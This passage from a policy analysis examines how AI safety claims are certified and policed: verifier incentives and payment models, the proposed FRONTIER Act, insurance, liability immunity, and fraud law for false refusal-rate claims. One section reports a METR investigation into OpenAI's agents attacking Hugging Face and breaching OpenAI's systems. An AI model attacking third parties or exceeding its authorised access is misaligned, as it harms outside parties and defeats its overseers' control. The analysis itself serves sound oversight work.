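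But an outcome standard such as "benefits outweigh risks" avoids going out of date partly because it doesn't specify how to judge whether a system meets it. Two assessors will be as able to disagree about that in 2036 as they are now. Verifiers that update their methods at different times will also produce results that buyers cannot compare. CDEI found a similar tension in other industries, where certification has to be robust enough to prevent unfounded certificates and flexible enough to improve. It recommended learning from results, for example by removing certifiers that perform badly, and making accreditation accessible to new firms that may have better techniques.

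It is hard to hold a developer to the 99.9% claim without a dated technical standard, because nobody can show that the developer failed the test unless the certificate names it. An outcome standard is more useful for deciding whether that test is still good enough. The law could require developers to keep risk acceptably low and let certificates refer to dated tests. Each test would have an expiry date and someone responsible for withdrawing it early if it stops working. This resembles the EU's system, in which detailed standards support broad legal requirements, but with much shorter review periods.

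Suppose the developer's model passed the first edition of the refusal standard on 1 March 2027 but would have failed the second edition, which came out six months later. The developer's statement that the model "passed the first edition on 1 March" is still true. Calling it false would punish the developer for not meeting requirements that nobody had written yet, and might discourage developers from making specific claims. The developer should still have to pass the new edition to keep its certificate, because users face the same danger whether or not anyone was to blame for missing it. If the developer keeps advertising the old result as proof that the model is safe now, what it knew at the time of each advertisement matters.

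The FRONTIER Act mostly preserves this distinction for developers. After each assessment, a developer would send the Under Secretary the version of its framework that applied during the period assessed. If the Under Secretary raised the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

The bill is harsher on verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An IVO that used the best methods available in 2027 and missed a danger that only a 2028 method could detect would have no express defence. That gives verifiers a strong incentive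 to look beyond the current tests, but also a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, whether or not it would make the model safer.

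## Who should choose and pay the certifiers?

An IVO that could lose its licence for missing a danger has a reason to be strict. But the developer is its client, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose any licensed IVO, so a developer that disliked its report could look for a more lenient verifier. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new laws on AI auditors, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate.

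An assessor can gain financially by hiding a problem if exposure is unlikely. In a hypothetical case, an assessor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavourable report carries a 50% risk of losing the contract, reporting the problem costs the assessor $2.5 million on average. If hiding it carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the assessor a business worth $20 million, the expected cost of hiding it is only $1 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% increases that cost to $4 million, which makes reporting the problem the less expensive choice.

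Competition can lower standards even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five verifiers use different methods, and each has a 20% chance of finding a doubtful model acceptable. A developer that could consult all five before hiring one would have a 67% chance of hearing at least one favourable opinion (1 − 0.8⁵). Over time, strict verifiers would lose customers to lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to reward better methods, but that depends on government removing bad verifiers, because paying customers may prefer lenient ones.

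### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments built from bundles of debts such as mortgages. Many top-rated CDOs later lost most of their value.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how payment affected credit ratings. In the first, the team at a rating agency that monitored existing collateralized debt obligations judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the two teams' accuracy also predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have been capable of more accurate ratings than some of those it issued. The second study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same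 companies differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. This made it harder for a bank to pay only for a rating it liked, but the bank could still take its next CDO to another agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

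Who pays the certifier does not explain every failure. The notified body that kept approving the French maker of breast implants filled with industrial silicone was assessing the company's quality system. An audit of procedures does not require checking what is inside the implants, regardless of who pays for it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different payment rules can make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The rules looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

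Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of their sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules.

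| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat checks | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

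For the repeat checks, staff from engineering colleges returned to the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Late in the second year, they also visited a sample of plants audited under the ordinary rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the college staff's measurements under both systems.

Under the ordinary rules, many false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in 2010), and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore came from the new rules and not just from more honest auditors.

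About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of a severe penalty.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

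A certifier could copy much of this for the 99.9% claim. A second team could rerun the refusal test with new requests. If the first team reported no failures in 3,000 requests and the second found nine, the regulator would have good reason to question the first result. Repeating an adequacy assessment would be less conclusive, since two competent IVOs can disagree about risk. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, far more than there are for AI.

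### Letting the developer pay

The FRONTIER Act would still have developers pay their certifiers, with some restrictions. For the annual compliance audit, the House text bars developers from making payment, or its amount, depend on the results. It has no such rule for IVOs, which make the harder judgement about whether safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest, including how they report their sources of funding. Those rules could ban payment that depends on results, but the bill does not require that.

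A ban on payment by results is almost effortless to adopt and stops the most blatant deals, in which the verifier's fee depends on its findings. It doesn't address the five-year contract in the earlier example, where the developer pays the full fee for a harsh report and then hires another verifier. Government could make this harder by fixing the contract's length in advance and requiring the developer to explain publicly why it changed verifiers.

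Licensing also narrows the developer's choice. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors without government licensing or protections for the auditors' financial independence. Fathom is right that a licence could keep out the worst assessors, but developers could still favour the most lenient of the licensed ones.

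### Assignment and pooled fees

Government could assign the verifiers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A developer would then gain nothing from sounding out five of them, and a verifier would not lose business by publishing unfavorable findings.

Random assignment would stop verifiers from competing for customers. A verifier that invented a better test would get no more work than one that used last year's, unless government could tell which test was better, and Hadfield and Clark doubted it had the expertise. A random draw could also send specialists in biological weapons to examine a developer whose main danger was cyberattacks. Officials could match verifiers to risks themselves, but they could then favour a developer through their choice of verifier.

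Paying certifiers from a common fund would break the financial link between them and the companies they assess, but it wouldn't settle who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation, funding and independence, because AI companies currently evaluate themselves or select their own assessors. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

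Whoever controlled the fund would have the influence individual developers have now. If contributions were voluntary, a company that supplied a third of the money could threaten to leave after a bad report. Compulsory fees would prevent this, but developers might still seek seats on the board that set the assessors' budgets. A fixed fee also gives an assessor little reason to work hard once it has the job, which is why the repeat checks in Gujarat mattered.

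### Public assessors

Government could employ the assessors itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. The small number of laboratories also greatly weakens the usual argument for private inspectors, which is that officials cannot visit thousands of sites.

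Money is an obstacle in the United States. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at $15 million and describes this as too small for systematic assessment. Brundage and colleagues thought their most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year. Auditing five developers at $3 million each would use up CAISI's whole budget. But $15 million is small compared with the $10 billion or more that a "very large" developer would have spent on AI, so Congress could provide enough money.

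Political pressure is harder to remove. A government may want its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, or rely on their models for defence. Officials who answer to the White House might be as reluctant to fail a favoured company as a private auditor is to fail a client. A public assessor would need protected funding and leaders whom politicians could not easily dismiss.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

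*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by both AI Frontiers and LawAI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own capital. LawAI argues elsewhere that insurers regulate their customers because lower risks allow cheaper policies and fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

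Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, most of them small and unrelated, but AI insurers have far less data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop ways to verify customers' security that would have let them push customers to reduce risk as well as price it. If frontier developers had to carry insurance, their insurers might therefore need certifiers to provide the evidence, though the insurers could hire them.

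Insurers may also face many losses at once, because one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of its users on the same day. Ordinary insurance depends on most customers having no claim in a given year. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that standard American policy wording now lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Compulsory insurance could work well for moderate losses and still leave developers with too little reason to prevent the worst ones. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but an insurer whose cover stopped at $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer could offer a discount of about that much, which would not persuade a developer to spend $5 million on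 the safeguard.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could extend the cover by requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. This brings in more capital, but the cover is still limited to the amount investors have put in.

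Trout (2024) proposes that government require developers of models above a certain size to buy insurance from it, at a price based on risk. Government could charge for the full $100 billion, which would give the developer good reason to buy the $5 million safeguard. But it would first have to estimate the risk, so it would still need a reliable assessor. Trout also accepts that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. For risks of that kind, insurance cannot replace checking the safeguards beforehand.

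### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act takes almost the opposite approach to the verifier's own financial liability. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, as long as the IVO had a licence at the time. The only exception is death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct.

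Suppose an IVO carelessly fails to test long conversations, and an attacker uses a long conversation to get help with a weapon that kills 60 people. The victims' families could not sue the IVO for carelessness. To sue for wilful misconduct, they would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than civil cases normally require. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. If the IVO had followed its legal duties and the government's guidance, it would win automatically. If the attack destroyed property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO even for wilful misconduct.

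There is a reasonable case for protecting IVOs from liability. An IVO that charged $2 million for an assessment and faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment would have an expected liability of $1 million, half its fee. Few small organisations could accept that, and insurers might refuse to cover them. The threat of such a judgment would also deter less than its size suggests, because an IVO with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million. The immunity also does not cover the developer, which controls the model and usually has far more money.

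These arguments support a limit on liability better than they support near-total immunity. If the law capped damages at several times the fee, a careless IVO would still lose money and an honest one could probably afford insurance. It is particularly hard to justify protecting an IVO that deliberately helps conceal a danger just because the resulting attack destroyed only property.

IVOs would still face some discipline. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence, which would ruin a firm that only did this work but might matter less to a large accounting firm. The bill also bans knowing misrepresentation in IVO reports, and requires IVOs to keep their supporting material for at least five years and show it to officials on request. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to Gujarat's repeat checks, although the bill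 doesn't require a random sample or a different IVO. Using this power regularly, with a second IVO that the developer had not chosen, would offset much of the conflict of interest.

### What METR's inquiry cost

An assessor can refuse a developer's fee and still depend on the developer. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit, the most basic kind. METR needed the credits to run AI agents, because the inquiry covered about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read. It relied heavily on these agents for the analysis,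 though it described them as often unreliable.

A news item on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page adds that METR used a model from the same family as the attackers. That model might share the attackers' blind spots, so the investigators would ideally have repeated some of the analysis with another company's model. Doing so would have required sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running a separate model on OpenAI's premises.

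OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records that commentators questioned these limits and the six days the investigators had on site. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it responded to some criticism by inviting the team back twice to resolve questions and supply more complete data.

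METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. A common fund could have paid for the credits, but it would not have removed the pressure on METR, because OpenAI could still decide whether to invite it back. A legal right of access, like the one IVOs would have, would help more.

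There are also too few assessors. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled way of paying for their work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. If the law required assessments before there were more assessors, developers might wait months for an assessment, and government would hesitate to revoke a bad IVO's licence because no other IVO could take over its work.

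Small organisations can also struggle with security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used a stolen METR access key for three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information. Security risks give developers a fair reason to be cautious about granting assessors deeper access, but developers can also use them as a convenient excuse to refuse it.

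### Capture

Capture occurs when a body that should oversee an industry comes to serve it. Even without bribery, an assessor may rely on developers for access, hire their former staff, and gradually adopt their view of which risks matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in September that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a paper Bogen co-wrote for the centre that month also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that keep new competitors out.

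The paper notes that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act has this gap, since its assessors would not examine whether a model discriminated against job applicants. Even a fully independent assessor would not examine such harms unless the law required it.

Bogen also argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. The Gujarat results support her. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution when audits became more accurate, but they already faced a regulator that could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity.

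## When is a false claim about an AI system fraud?

In an ordinary American civil case, a developer commits fraud if it makes a false statement of material fact, knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is true, and intends someone to rely on it, and that person relies on it and suffers a loss. Other laws drop some of these conditions, usually reliance and loss. Which laws apply depends largely on who heard the claim. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime even if the agency is not fooled, but no general American law forbids lying to a private certifier.

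### The elements of fraud

In the running example, the developer tells a hospital that its model refuses at least 99.9% of a defined class of dangerous requests, and the hospital pays $500,000 for a year's access. The true rate is 99.7%, so the model gives three times as many dangerous answers as the claim allows.

The hospital must first show that the developer made a false statement of fact. "The most responsible AI company in the world" is puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove true or false, and courts usually do not hold a company to it. Pao, Brien and Quinn note in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that courts often treat general statements about safety and responsible governance this way. A technical term removes much of this protection because a court can compare the claim with the term's definition. One court, for example, held the self-driving car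 company Cruise to the industry's meaning of "Level 4". A refusal rate measured under a named standard is among the safety claims least likely to count as puffery.

Words such as "all" and "every" can also make a general claim testable. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose incident-reporting system covers one family of models, but whose chief executive tells investors that it covers every system customers build on them. A developer that advertised a narrow certificate as covering all dangerous requests would be similarly exposed to a fraud claim.

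A sincere opinion can also be misleading if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says "We believe our model is safe" could mislead investors in the same way if it had never tested the model.

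A false statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable person making the decision. The difference between 99.9% and 99.89% would probably not change the hospital's decision, but it could determine whether a certifier with a 99.9% pass mark issues a certificate. A threefold rise in dangerous answers is more likely to matter to the hospital, particularly if patients will use the model.

The hospital must also have relied on the claim, which it would struggle to show if its own tests had already found a rate of 99.7%. Finally, it must have lost something. If an accurately described model would have cost $400,000, the hospital has lost about $100,000. People injured in an attack planned with the model never heard the claim, so they generally could not sue for fraud, although they might sue for negligence. The developer's liability for fraud may therefore be tiny compared with the harm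 its model does.

### An honest error, a hidden result and a test that nobody ran

The remaining element is scienter, the developer's state of mind. The classic English case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. In fact the company needed a government department's consent, which the directors honestly thought they were sure to get, but the department largely refused it. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud. A speaker commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. An unreasonable belief may be evidence of dishonesty but is not itself fraud. American courts take broadly the same approach.

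In the first version of the example, the developer tests its system on 3,000 requests and uses another AI model to classify the answers. That model misclassifies nine dangerous answers as refusals, and the developer honestly reports a perfect score. This is not fraud, but the hospital might still sue for breach of contract if the developer promised a 99.9% refusal rate, or for negligence if the developer should have checked the classifications.

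If the developer learns in June that the judge was unreliable, and another hospital is about to sign a contract because of the March result, the developer generally has to correct the statement before the hospital signs.

In the second version, a second test correctly finds the nine failures, but a manager deletes the result and approves an advertisement claiming 99.9%. This is the clearest case of fraud. Fraud is harder to prove if the engineer who knew about the failures never spoke to the person who wrote the advertisement. American courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees knew to establish the company's state of mind.

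New reporting duties may make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Pao and colleagues point out that Connecticut will require large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Illinois has a similar rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For example, an executive who received a summary in April of reports that the safeguards failed in long conversations would have difficulty explaining an unqualified safety claim in May.

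In the third version, nobody runs the test that would have exposed the problem. How the law treats this depends on why:

- Engineers see dangerous answers in long conversations and propose a test, but a manager cancels it so that the company can keep advertising 99.9%. This is probably reckless and therefore enough for civil fraud. It may also count as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said this requires someone to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.
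- The developer has never measured its refusal rate and makes the number up. A figure as precise as 99.9% implies that somebody measured it, and the developer knows that nobody did.
- The developer has good results from a recent test, sees no warning signs, and skips another test to save money. This may be careless, but it is probably not fraud.

The tamper-evident log of test runs described earlier would not show which of these happened, because a cancelled test leaves no run to record. Investigators would need messages, meeting notes and witnesses.

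### Which law protects which listener?

The same false claim can break several American laws if the developer repeats it to different people.

| Listener | Main law | State of mind required | Must the listener have relied on the claim and lost money? | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private customer | Common-law fraud | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | The customer |
| Federal agency | False-statements statute | Knowing and wilful falsehood | No | Federal prosecutors |
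| Federal buyer | False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | No, but the falsehood must be material to payment | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf |
| Investor | Securities law, mainly Rule 10b-5 | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Yes in private suits, though courts may presume reliance; no for the regulator | Investors, the securities regulator (SEC) or federal prosecutors |
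| Consumer | Federal Trade Commission Act | None | No, if the claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Anyone whose money or property the scheme targets | Wire fraud statute | Intent to defraud | No | Federal prosecutors |

A developer that knowingly gives a false refusal rate to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, may break the false-statements statute. Prosecutors would have to prove that the falsehood could have influenced an official decision, but not that it did. The maximum prison sentence for an individual is usually five years.

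The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times what it loses to a supplier's false requests for payment, plus a penalty for each request. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) involved a mental-health clinic that billed a public health programme for treatment by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that an invoice can be false if it makes specific claims about the service but doesn't disclose that the supplier broke a material requirement. Lawyers call this implied certification. An invoice for "certified model access" could therefore be false if the developer knows the model no longer meets the contract's 99.9% requirement. But if the agency learns of the failure and keeps paying, the developer can argue that the requirement was not material.

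In *SuperValu* (2023), the Court held that scienter under the False Claims Act depends on what a company actually believed. Pharmacies accused of misreporting their prices had argued that their reports fit an objectively reasonable reading of an ambiguous pricing rule, and that what they believed at the time did not matter. In the running example, the contract might not specify whether a model has "refused" if it declines in its first line and then gives half a recipe. If the developer's staff thought this counted as a failure but reported it as a refusal, a lawyer's more generous reading later would not protect the company.

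Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in securities law, applies to private companies selling shares as well as to those on a stock exchange. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue under the rule for pure silence, but can sue over a half-truth, where an omission makes something the company said misleading. A developer may therefore be safe under this rule if it publishes no refusal rate, but it tells investors a half-truth if it publishes its only clean run and hides the 99 failed ones.

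Consumer law is strictest in one respect, because the FTC does not have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that advertises 99.9% without testing may break the law even if the figure later proves right. The honest developer with the faulty AI judge could also face an order to stop making the claim. Consumers cannot sue under the federal act, but many state laws let them sue.

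The wire fraud statute covers schemes that use electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting and argued that it had not meant to cause the state any financial loss. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that a material lie told to obtain money under a contract can be fraud even if the liar intends to give fair value in return. A developer that lied about its certificate could therefore commit wire fraud even if the hospital got a useful model at a fair price. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years.

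Britain has tried to remove the need to prove what senior managers knew. Under a law in force since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. If a salesman in London lied to a hospital about the refusal rate, his employer could face an unlimited fine even if its directors knew nothing about the lie. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the salesman was dishonest, so the offence does not cover honest errors.

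### Rules written for AI developers

Newer laws and bills contain their own rules on false statements. The table includes four separate rules from the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind | Good-faith exception | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework | None stated | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
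| New York, RAISE Act | Includes materially false or misleading reports to the state on incidents and catastrophic risk | Apparently none | Probably similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | None stated | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
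| FRONTIER Act, transparency reports (proposed) | Inaccurate statements or false impressions about any required subject | Knowledge | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment reports (proposed) | Material misrepresentations or omissions | None stated | No | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
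| FRONTIER Act, company filings (proposed) | False information about the developer's identity, owners or contacts | None stated | No | $10,000 per day | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO reports and opinions (proposed) | Material misrepresentations or omissions by the IVO | Knowledge | No | Loss of licence, but no fine | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests from notified bodies or national authorities | None required, though intent can affect the fine | No | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher | National authorities |
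| AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers from providers of general-purpose models to the Commission's requests for information | Intent or negligence | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission |

California's rule has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three share a template, with heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law creates no private right to sue, and under California's, only the attorney general can seek penalties. A misled customer would have to sue under ordinary fraud or consumer law.

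The state rules go further than fraud law because they can punish carelessness. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a materially false statement avoids liability only if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer with the faulty AI judge was honest, but if it had never checked the judge against human experts, California could argue that its claim of a perfect score was unreasonable.

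These rules, however, concern catastrophic risk. A false claim about how often a model refuses chemical-weapon requests could fall within them, but one about how accurately it diagnoses cancer usually would not. California bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fine applies only to large developers.

The AI Act's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under Article 101. But the Act's rules on false information cover only answers to official requests. False claims in advertisements come under Europe's consumer laws instead.

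### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under the developer's framework, which would probably cover a test of whether the model refuses to help with chemical weapons. Knowingly including a false result in the report would break the law, but putting the same false figure on a billboard would not break this particular rule.

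The ban covers knowingly conveying a false impression as well as making inaccurate statements. A developer that ran a test 100 times and reported only the one clean run could break it even if every sentence in the report was accurate. If the developer published the successful run and redacted the failed ones as "details of safeguards", a court would have to decide whether the report as a whole gave a false impression.

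Unlike California's rule, the bill does not require the falsehood to be material, so a knowingly wrong statement about which languages the model supports could be a violation. Because the bill does require knowledge, its exception for good-faith, reasonable statements matters much less than it does in California. A developer that carelessly believed its own false figure would not violate the ban even without the exception. The ban applies when the developer makes the statement, and the bill does not expressly require the developer to correct a transparency report that it later discovers was wrong.

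The maximum fine for a false report is unclear. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. If a false report stays on the developer's website for 100 days, prosecutors could argue that the maximum is $100 million. The developer could reply that the bill bans making a false statement in a report, which it did only once, so the maximum is $1 million. Congress could settle this by specifying whether a false report remains a violation until the developer corrects it.

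The bill is stricter about post-assessment reports, which very large developers would send to the Under Secretary after each IVO assessment. It would penalize any material misrepresentation or omission in them, even one made unknowingly or in good faith. A developer could be fined for an honest mistake about its safeguards in a report to the government, but not for the same mistake in a public transparency report. The difference may be deliberate, since an official deciding whether to intervene needs accurate information, but the bill doesn't explain it.

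Some false reports have no specific penalty. The bill requires developers to report serious incidents, and large developers to send the government regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It does not expressly ban false statements in either. The general false-statements statute would probably cover these statements, because they go to a federal agency, but prosecutors would have to prove that the developer lied knowingly and wilfully.

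The bill could also weaken existing law, because its limits on state rules extend to disclosures about catastrophic risk. Ordinary fraud and consumer law would survive, since the bill leaves alone general laws that do not target AI developers, but it might displace California's ban on careless false statements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Representative Trahan's office as saying that the legislation would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer that made an unreasonable but honest claim in a transparency report might then face no penalty under any AI-specific rule. The version that Trahan outlined in November would avoid this by preserving stronger state laws.

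### What happens to a verifier that lies?

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO's main penalty would be losing its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if the IVO failed to meet its obligations. The attorney general might also be able to get a court order requiring compliance, although that power appears under the heading "Developer violations".

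General law would fill part of this gap. An IVO official could break the false-statements statute, and face prison, by signing a report's certificate of accuracy for the Under Secretary while knowing that the model had failed. The immunity described earlier concerns claims for losses from catastrophes, so it should not prevent a prosecution. It also should not stop investors from suing an IVO whose fraudulent report inflated a developer's share price, if their losses were unrelated to a catastrophe. Those investors would still have to prove every element of securities fraud.

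### Lies told only to a certifier

Suppose the developer gives an IVO a forged log that shows one clean test run and omits the 99 failures before it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not expressly forbid giving an IVO false evidence during an assessment. The ban on false transparency reports does not apply, because the log is not part of one. The penalty for misrepresentation in a post-assessment report applies only once the developer sends a false report to the government.

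The nearest rule requires the developer to give the IVO access, on request, to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. If the IVO asked for every test log and the developer withheld the real one, the developer broke this rule and could be fined up to $1 million for each day it withheld the log. The rule covers hidden documents better than lies. If the IVO asks an engineer whether the model has ever failed and the engineer falsely says no, the developer has still provided access to its staff. If the IVO never asks for the other logs, the developer has not refused a request.

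The bill also penalises developers that fail to send the IVO a written reply to its report, and a court might decide that a false reply does not satisfy this duty. But the express ban on misrepresentation refers to the post-assessment report, which goes to the Under Secretary, so the developer could argue that the ban does not cover a false reply to the IVO.

The bill also sets no fine for breaking its five-year recordkeeping rule. A developer that later deleted the real log to obstruct a federal investigation could still be prosecuted under a general law on destroying records, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. That law probably would not cover a developer that deleted the log through carelessness.

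The false-statements statute might also apply to the forged log. Courts have upheld convictions for false statements made to state and private bodies when the matter was within a federal agency's authority. An IVO would hold a federal licence and report to a federal official, so lying to one would probably qualify. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case if the developer lied to AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, or to an auditor hired under the voluntary White House Accord, because no agency would normally have power over the result.

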